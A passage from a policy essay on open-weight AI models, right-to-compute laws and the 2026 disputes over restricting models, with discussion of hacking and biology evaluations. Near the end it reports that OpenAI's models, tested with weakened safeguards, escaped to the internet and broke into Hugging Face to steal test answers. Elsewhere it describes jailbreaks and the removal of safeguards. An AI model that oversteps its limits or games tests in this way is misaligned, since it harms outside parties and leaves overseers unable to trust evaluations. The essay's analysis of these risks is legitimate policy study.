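Supporters of these laws also want to stop local governments from blocking data centers. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) lists data center moratoriums and "discriminatory energy use regulation" among the policies that legislators should have to weigh more carefully. Chinault said the bill would prevent bans based solely on scale or energy use.

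New York has already adopted the kind of policy they had in mind. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses permits for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect electricity customers and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*).

If a Montana county did the same, a developer could argue that the pause restricted the use of computing infrastructure. The act's nuisance exception would help the county if it was concerned about noise or fumes, but probably not if it was concerned about electricity bills, since nuisance law mostly protects people's use of their land. In that case, the county would have to convince a judge that keeping bills down was an interest of the highest order and that a pause was the least restrictive way to do it.

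The Reason Foundation proposed narrowing New Hampshire's nuisance exception so that towns could consider nuisance only before approving a data center. It worried that a town might otherwise approve one, change its mind after an election and call the building a public nuisance. Investors need some protection against that, but neighbors often can't tell how loud the cooling fans will be until they are running.

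Data centers became much less popular while legislatures were considering these bills. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 98 of 308 earlier data center bills, about 32 percent, offered or increased incentives for building them. Of 473 bills for the 2026 sessions, about 54, or 11 percent, dealt with incentives.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that they almost always voted for the restrictions. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Data center opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, not dangerous AI models.

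Repair campaigners, by contrast, won large majorities in Massachusetts and Maine. The voters and the questions were different, but so was the distribution of benefits and burdens. Most drivers can expect to need a repair, whereas a data center's customers may live far from the people who hear its noise.

A defender of the right to compute could reply that rights exist to protect people even when they are unpopular, and that a right a majority could vote away would offer little protection. But people who live near data centers can claim rights too. TechRadar's *A step too far?* reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes. A court choosing between these claims would be weighing one group's property against another's, and calling only one claim a right would not decide the case.

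States may also be unwilling to overrule their towns. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local rules to get more housing built, but says they are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as data centers.

### Access to AI as a human right

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called *Abundant Intelligence* that people may eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right. A year earlier, he had raised the idea on a podcast of "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

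Montana's act does nothing for a rancher who can't afford chips. A human right to AI would help only if somebody had a duty to provide it, and Altman did not say who. If governments had to pay for everyone's access, much of the money would probably go to companies that sell it, such as OpenAI. In the same post, Altman called for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, so he had a commercial reason to describe demand for AI in terms of rights.

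The two rights would also give people different amounts of control. A subscriber, unlike someone who runs a model on their own computer, depends on a company that can change the model or close the account. Montana's act would not prevent either. A right to AI could protect subscribers from losing an account unfairly, much as utility customers have some protection against losing their electricity. Such a right would also require many more data centers, and few of the towns that voted in November wanted one.

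## Open weights and the evidence on their risks, 2023 to 2026

Politicians began arguing about open-weight models in 2023. That February, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

### The first fights over open weights

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Others were soon arguing about the release of models. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of LLaMA. They feared that people would use it for fraud, spam and malware.

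Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organized an open letter in reply that October. The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Researchers were divided too. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, and suggested alternatives such as staged release.

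President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the question, and its agency NTIA, which had supported repair exemptions in 2015, did the work. In July 2024 NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for emerging risks but not to restrict the weights of the systems then available. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could perfectly predict what models will be able to do. NTIA acknowledged that it knew little about future models and wanted the government to gather evidence and prepare possible responses.

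The FDA had taken a similar position on repair companies in 2018, leaving the burden of proof on people who wanted new rules. But the FDA could still regulate those companies if evidence of danger appeared later. If a government waits for evidence about an open model, it can restrict future releases, but it cannot undo the release of that model.

### SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Examples of critical harm were mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500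 million in damage.

Developers of open models said they could not meet two of the duties. The first was to be able to shut the model down completely, which a company cannot do when copies are on other people's servers. Legislators largely fixed this by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled.

The second duty was harder to fix. It required developers to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models as well as the originals. The original developer stayed responsible unless somebody else adapted the model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At the speed and price assumed earlier for Nvidia's H200 chip, that much computing costs about $42 million, far more than most people spend on adapting a model. Meta and other open developers said they could not foresee or prevent what strangers would do with their weights.

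Wiener's supporters replied that reasonable care does not require a guarantee of safety, and that a developer who expects strangers to turn a model into a weapon should not release it. The two sides disagreed about whether developers should be responsible for changes that others make. Kansas legislators later settled that question for repair in manufacturers' favor by protecting them from liability for independent repairs.

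Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons other than its effect on open models. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill regulated harmless uses of a model as strictly as risky ones. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

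Newsom's point about size looks stronger now. DeepSeek trained V3 with about one twenty-fifth of the computing operations in SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have applied to it.

### Measuring marginal risk step by step

NTIA's advice depended on the marginal risk of open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out a six-step method for assessing that risk. One of its examples was the risk of criminals using open models to find security flaws in software automatically.

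1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it could be a lone hacker, a small group or a government, searching for a flaw to exploit.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one, while defenders have to protect against all of them.
3. List the existing defenses. Companies use several layers of security, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
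4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search with one. They also doubted that the makers of closed models could reliably spot this kind of misuse, because security engineers make the same requests as criminals.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use AI to find their own flaws, and they have better access to their own systems.
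6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep getting better tools than attackers, that they would pay to use them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that it was high for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models can be adapted to depict a particular person, can run on a phone, and had already been used to hurt people.

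The method shows exactly where two people disagree. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, including the one by Seger and colleagues, they found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They added that this did not make those studies wrong. They concluded that existing research could not properly measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, not that the risk was small. Some of the 25 authors worked for organizations that release or promote open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

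As its authors acknowledged, the method does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot tell a company whether to release a model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The method centers on comparing models with existing tools and closed models, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

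### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI did make that comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Testers usually check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that safeguard. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers removed it, then trained the model further to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would have remained responsible for the modified version if the attacker had spent less than $10 million.

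In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its high-risk threshold. The modified model generally did better than other open models, but often only slightly. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its improvement on a separate set of professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might make that many attempts on a copied program, but somebody would probably notice them on a live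 system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below the high-risk threshold. The researchers gave their extra training only to gpt-oss and not to rival open models, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The researchers also warned that even small open models might cross the threshold if progress continued.

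### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If people can remove a safeguard after release, a developer might do better to leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount of some biology material. The researchers found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, so halving the material made no noticeable difference.

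More thorough filtering of training data worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models from scratch on what remained. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short chunks of text) on the subject. The filtered models resisted this training in almost every test, and did so much better than models with safeguards added after training. They were no worse at unrelated tasks.

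These models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion weights each, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, because an attacker needs much of the same knowledge as an ordinary programmer.

### Hacking tests in 2026

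In 2026 open models began to succeed at the kind of task that gpt-oss had failed. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and government testers in Britain and the United States both judged it the best open model at hacking then available. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11.

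Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 a month later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

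Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a more realistic task. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before it delivers them to users, which gives attackers a chance to find the flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from a person's computer if they just visited a malicious website.

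Skilled hackers were already exploiting this delay before AI could do it for them. The marginal risk is that the attack is now cheap and more people can carry it out. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes faster, the kind of remedy that the fifth step of the marginal-risk method is meant to identify. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the website.

### How far behind open models are

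The gap between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could create complete attacks by itself. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They add that about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had made strong abilities of the same kind available to everyone.

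In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, its nearest match was a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

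Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. On an index that combines hacking tests, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

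AISI and Epoch measured the gap differently, so their estimates don't show that it widened between July and October. AISI counted the months between the release dates of two models. Epoch counted back from October, and a gap measured that way grows every day until a better open model comes out. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was roughly four or five months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed models when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps would be longer if companies had reached the same level earlier with models they kept private, which they may have done.

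These comparisons measure ability, but a criminal also cares about whether a model will help. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards before testing their hacking skills, which ordinary customers cannot do. An open model six months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the best closed one. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards but never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's result for the earlier model is consistent with this finding.

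### Biology

Public evidence on biology is much more limited. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also noted that finding information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

Models have improved a great deal since then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. A detailed wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time, so the test shows that the model's safeguards are weak but doesn't establish whether it has dangerous knowledge.

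The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of those it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

GLM-5.2, an open model, may have passed OpenAI's threshold for high risk in biology, which gpt-oss stayed below. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as high-risk in this area. A year later CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. This is only an inference, since overall ability is not the same as ability in biology and OpenAI may have classified ChatGPT Agent cautiously.

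### Documented misuse

The best-documented harm from open models is still fake sexual images, which Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. Evidence that criminals have used open language models for serious attacks is harder to find. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is software that lets a model carry out tasks, and open-source agents can run on closed models, so the phrase doesn't show that the attack used an open model.

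Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favors open models, tried to check the warnings against what had happened. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April.

Later that month, there was a rush of reports of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The reports do not settle the question, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a reported flaw has not necessarily been exploited.

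The lack of known cases of misuse is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used Claude, its closed model, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic knew because it could see how customers used the model. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines, so investigators have to work backward from an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used. The FDA had a similar problem with medical device repairs, because outside repair companies had no duty to report accidents.

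### Measuring the benefits

Supporters of open weights rarely measure the benefits as carefully as they want others to measure the risks. A fair test would compare what people can do with open models to what they can already do with closed ones.

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so what users pay may differ. The savings are large for a small company checking its own software, but they are also available to attackers.

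Open weights offer hospitals and banks a privacy advantage, because they can run a model without sending confidential records to its developer, but they need suitable hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data center chips that few people have at home. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. People who want complete privacy at home therefore have to accept a weaker model, which matters more for some uses than for others.

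Open weights also help safety researchers, who can study a model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes old results impossible to check. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai, much as outside engineers might have inspected Volkswagen's engine software if they had been able to read it. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers who want to know where a model's biases come from also need its training data, which developers of open models often keep private.

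Defenders benefit too. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Z.ai compiled the list itself and could have found those flaws without publishing the model's weights. Defenders chosen by Anthropic found more than four times as many with a closed model.

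The extra benefit of open weights goes mainly to defenders whom no company has chosen to give access to its models, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. They can search for flaws without applying, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through the work. How many of them have the time, skill and hardware is unknown. This matters a great deal because the sixth step of Kapoor and colleagues' analysis assumed that defenders would make good use of these tools.

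## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market for almost three weeks. The model was closed, so its maker, Anthropic, could switch it off. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model that was nearly as capable and promised to publish its weights. US officials then had to decide whether to restrict a model that nobody could switch off once its weights were public, and American technology companies disagreed about what the officials should do.

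### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the directive required Anthropic to have a license to export either model to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the order covered its own foreign employees and that it gave no specific details of the security concern.

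In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting it, even though the user never received a copy. The department had also read the word "export" broadly in the 1990s, when it included posting encryption code on the internet.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers used prompts to get the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

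By Anthropic's account, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the government had withdrawn a closed model over something a Chinese rival could also do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and most of the government's argument is not public.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also proposed a scale for rating ways around safeguards. The first criterion, how far a method takes a user beyond existing tools, amounts to marginal risk.

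Anthropic did not deny that government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that officials had done so without a transparent process set out in law. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. After that, companies that relied on open models had some reason to worry about what officials might do next.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

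Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and said it would publish the weights on July 27. It said the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in the company's tests. British and American government testers found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. K3 was cheap, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that businesses were questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI.

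Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on July 20, lists the options they had considered. The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a license. Security agencies could publish a warning. The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these ideas, but some of those colleagues had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

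On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. A developer distills a model by sending it a large number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, which Kratsios called legitimate. He objected to companies secretly copying a competitor's model on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he had made a similar accusation against Chinese firms in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table".

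Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. That makes the accusation plausible, but those exchanges predate Fable.

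China's government denied the accusations on July 27. A spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American threats "lack any actual evidence" and pointed out how soon the Chinese models had followed the American ones. The dates partly support this argument, because export controls limited public access to Fable 5 to about 18 days between its release and Kimi K3's launch. But Moonshot had another 11 days before it published the weights, and it could also have distilled older Claude models. The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

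Anthropic also faced the objection that it was poorly placed to complain about others training on its work, since AI companies had trained on other people's work without asking. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

The dispute over distillation is about property rather than danger. If Moonshot copied Fable, it wronged Anthropic whether or not it published the result. Publication makes the copying harder to remedy, because a court could order Moonshot to delete its own copy but could not make everyone else delete theirs. The White House therefore tried to treat the two issues separately, threatening companies that distilled American models while saying it supported open weights.

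### The letter of July 24

Two days after the accusation, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. The programmer Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta, in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, held back before signing, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

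The signatories appeal to American leadership in their title and write that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, but they never call access to open weights a right. A rights claim would have put the burden of proof on officials, whereas officials can answer an appeal to national advantage by saying that a restriction would increase it. The argument also fits American models better than Chinese ones, and the signatories do not mention China or Kimi K3, though the proposed restrictions were aimed at them.

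#### Access

The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. The British price comparisons support the claim about cost, but independent access is harder with the largest models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes about a dozen chips. Most small organizations will rent access from a cloud company instead. They get a cheaper model and a choice of hosts, but a ban on hosting would still end their access.

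#### Competition

The second claim is that open weights create competition among the companies that develop models and those that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, welcomed Chinese models because they "apply some price pressure". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, both critics of Chinese models, found that the United States has no open-weight alternative to them at the price and performance the market demands.

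Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, responded to the enthusiasm for Kimi by arguing that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* says that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Ball has a point, since it is harder to earn back the cost of training a model if a rival gives away a similar one. But in May investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion, even though strong Chinese open models were already available.

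The low prices might not last. The House committees describe open-weight distribution as a state-subsidized Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say that China has begun to profit from it. A company could charge more for its next model or keep it closed, but it could not raise the price of a model that customers had already downloaded. Subscribers to a closed model lack that protection.

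#### Customer control

The signatories write that customers want to know they will not be "locked into a single provider", and that open weights let organizations control their own data, adapt models and run them wherever they need to. This part of their argument sounds most like that of repair campaigners, such as farmers who want to fix their tractors without calling the dealer.

The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence for this claim. Businesses that had built products on the model lost access to it within hours because of a dispute between its maker and the government. Nobody could have cut off a business in this way if it were running a downloaded model on its own machines.

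Having a model's weights still leaves much outside the customer's control. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Developers may also attach conditions to a model's use. Moonshot's license for its earlier Kimi K2 model required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

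The comparison with repair also fails because the obstacle comes from a different party. A farmer's dispute is with the company that sold the tractor, whereas Moonshot wanted people to have its weights and the threat to access came from the US government. The complaint about lock-in applies better to companies that sell closed models, some of which signed the letter. The letter asks policymakers for more computing power for researchers, shared training data and no "premature restrictions", but it doesn't commit these companies to publish anything.

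#### Security through openness

The fourth claim is that openness makes AI safer, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outsiders can find and fix problems. An incident that became known a week earlier helped the signatories' case.

In July, Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, detected an intruder that turned out to be an AI agent working by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff wanted AI to help them analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the analysis required submitting the attacker's real commands, and the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending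 any stolen passwords outside the company.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their safeguards reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. This supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, since Hugging Face had been unable to establish which model had attacked it.

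The case for open weights is somewhat weaker than it looks. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a program that gives vetted defenders freer use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would still have had to send the data to OpenAI. Hugging Face, which signed the letter, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

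The signatories cite the history of open-source software to argue that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Programmers can read source code, find a flaw and publish a fix, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw once people update. Weights are an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, though researchers can study how they behave. Releasing a safer version of a model also doesn't stop attackers from using the old one. The signatories acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

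They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This demand is their closest to a rights claim, because it leaves the burden of proof with regulators. It shares the right-to-compute laws' weakness against irreversible disasters.

#### Who signed

Many signatories had money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that its biggest customers are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds products on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. The House committees later named DoorDash, another signatory, as a user of Chinese models.

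Cisco and IBM also signed, three months after supporting the Colorado bill to exempt critical infrastructure from the repair law. Cisco's representative had argued that repair information would help attackers. Model weights are usually more useful to an attacker than a wiring diagram, so Cisco would need another reason to favor making weights public but not router diagrams. An obvious one is that Cisco sells and repairs routers but uses other companies' AI models.

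### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a July 27 company post titled *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

Amodei described two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open models from any country may pose a higher risk here, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but that stopping American businesses from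 using them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and prevent smuggling. It should act against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with weaker models from startups and universities exempt.

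Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, in some uses, competition, but disagreed about security. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. The signatories do not answer this, because their argument about attackers and defenders covers only cybersecurity. Amodei gave no evidence that current open models can help someone make such a weapon, and wrote that tests should settle the question.

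Amodei's testing proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but it would be much harder for open models to meet. A closed model can pass because of its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic sold one to the public only because it had filters. Anyone with the weights could remove such filters, so an open model would have to be safe without them. A developer whose model failed could not publish it. Anthropic opposes banning open weights as a category, but its rule could still block the most capable open models case by case, unless developers find safeguards that still work after the weights are released. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might provide them.

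The other difficulty is that Moonshot does not need American permission to publish in China. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until it does, the United States could require models to pass the tests before they are sold or hosted in America, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests. That would encourage Chinese companies that want American customers to make safer models. But if a model failed, the rule would have the flaw Amodei saw in a ban, because it would restrict legitimate businesses while criminals could still download the weights.

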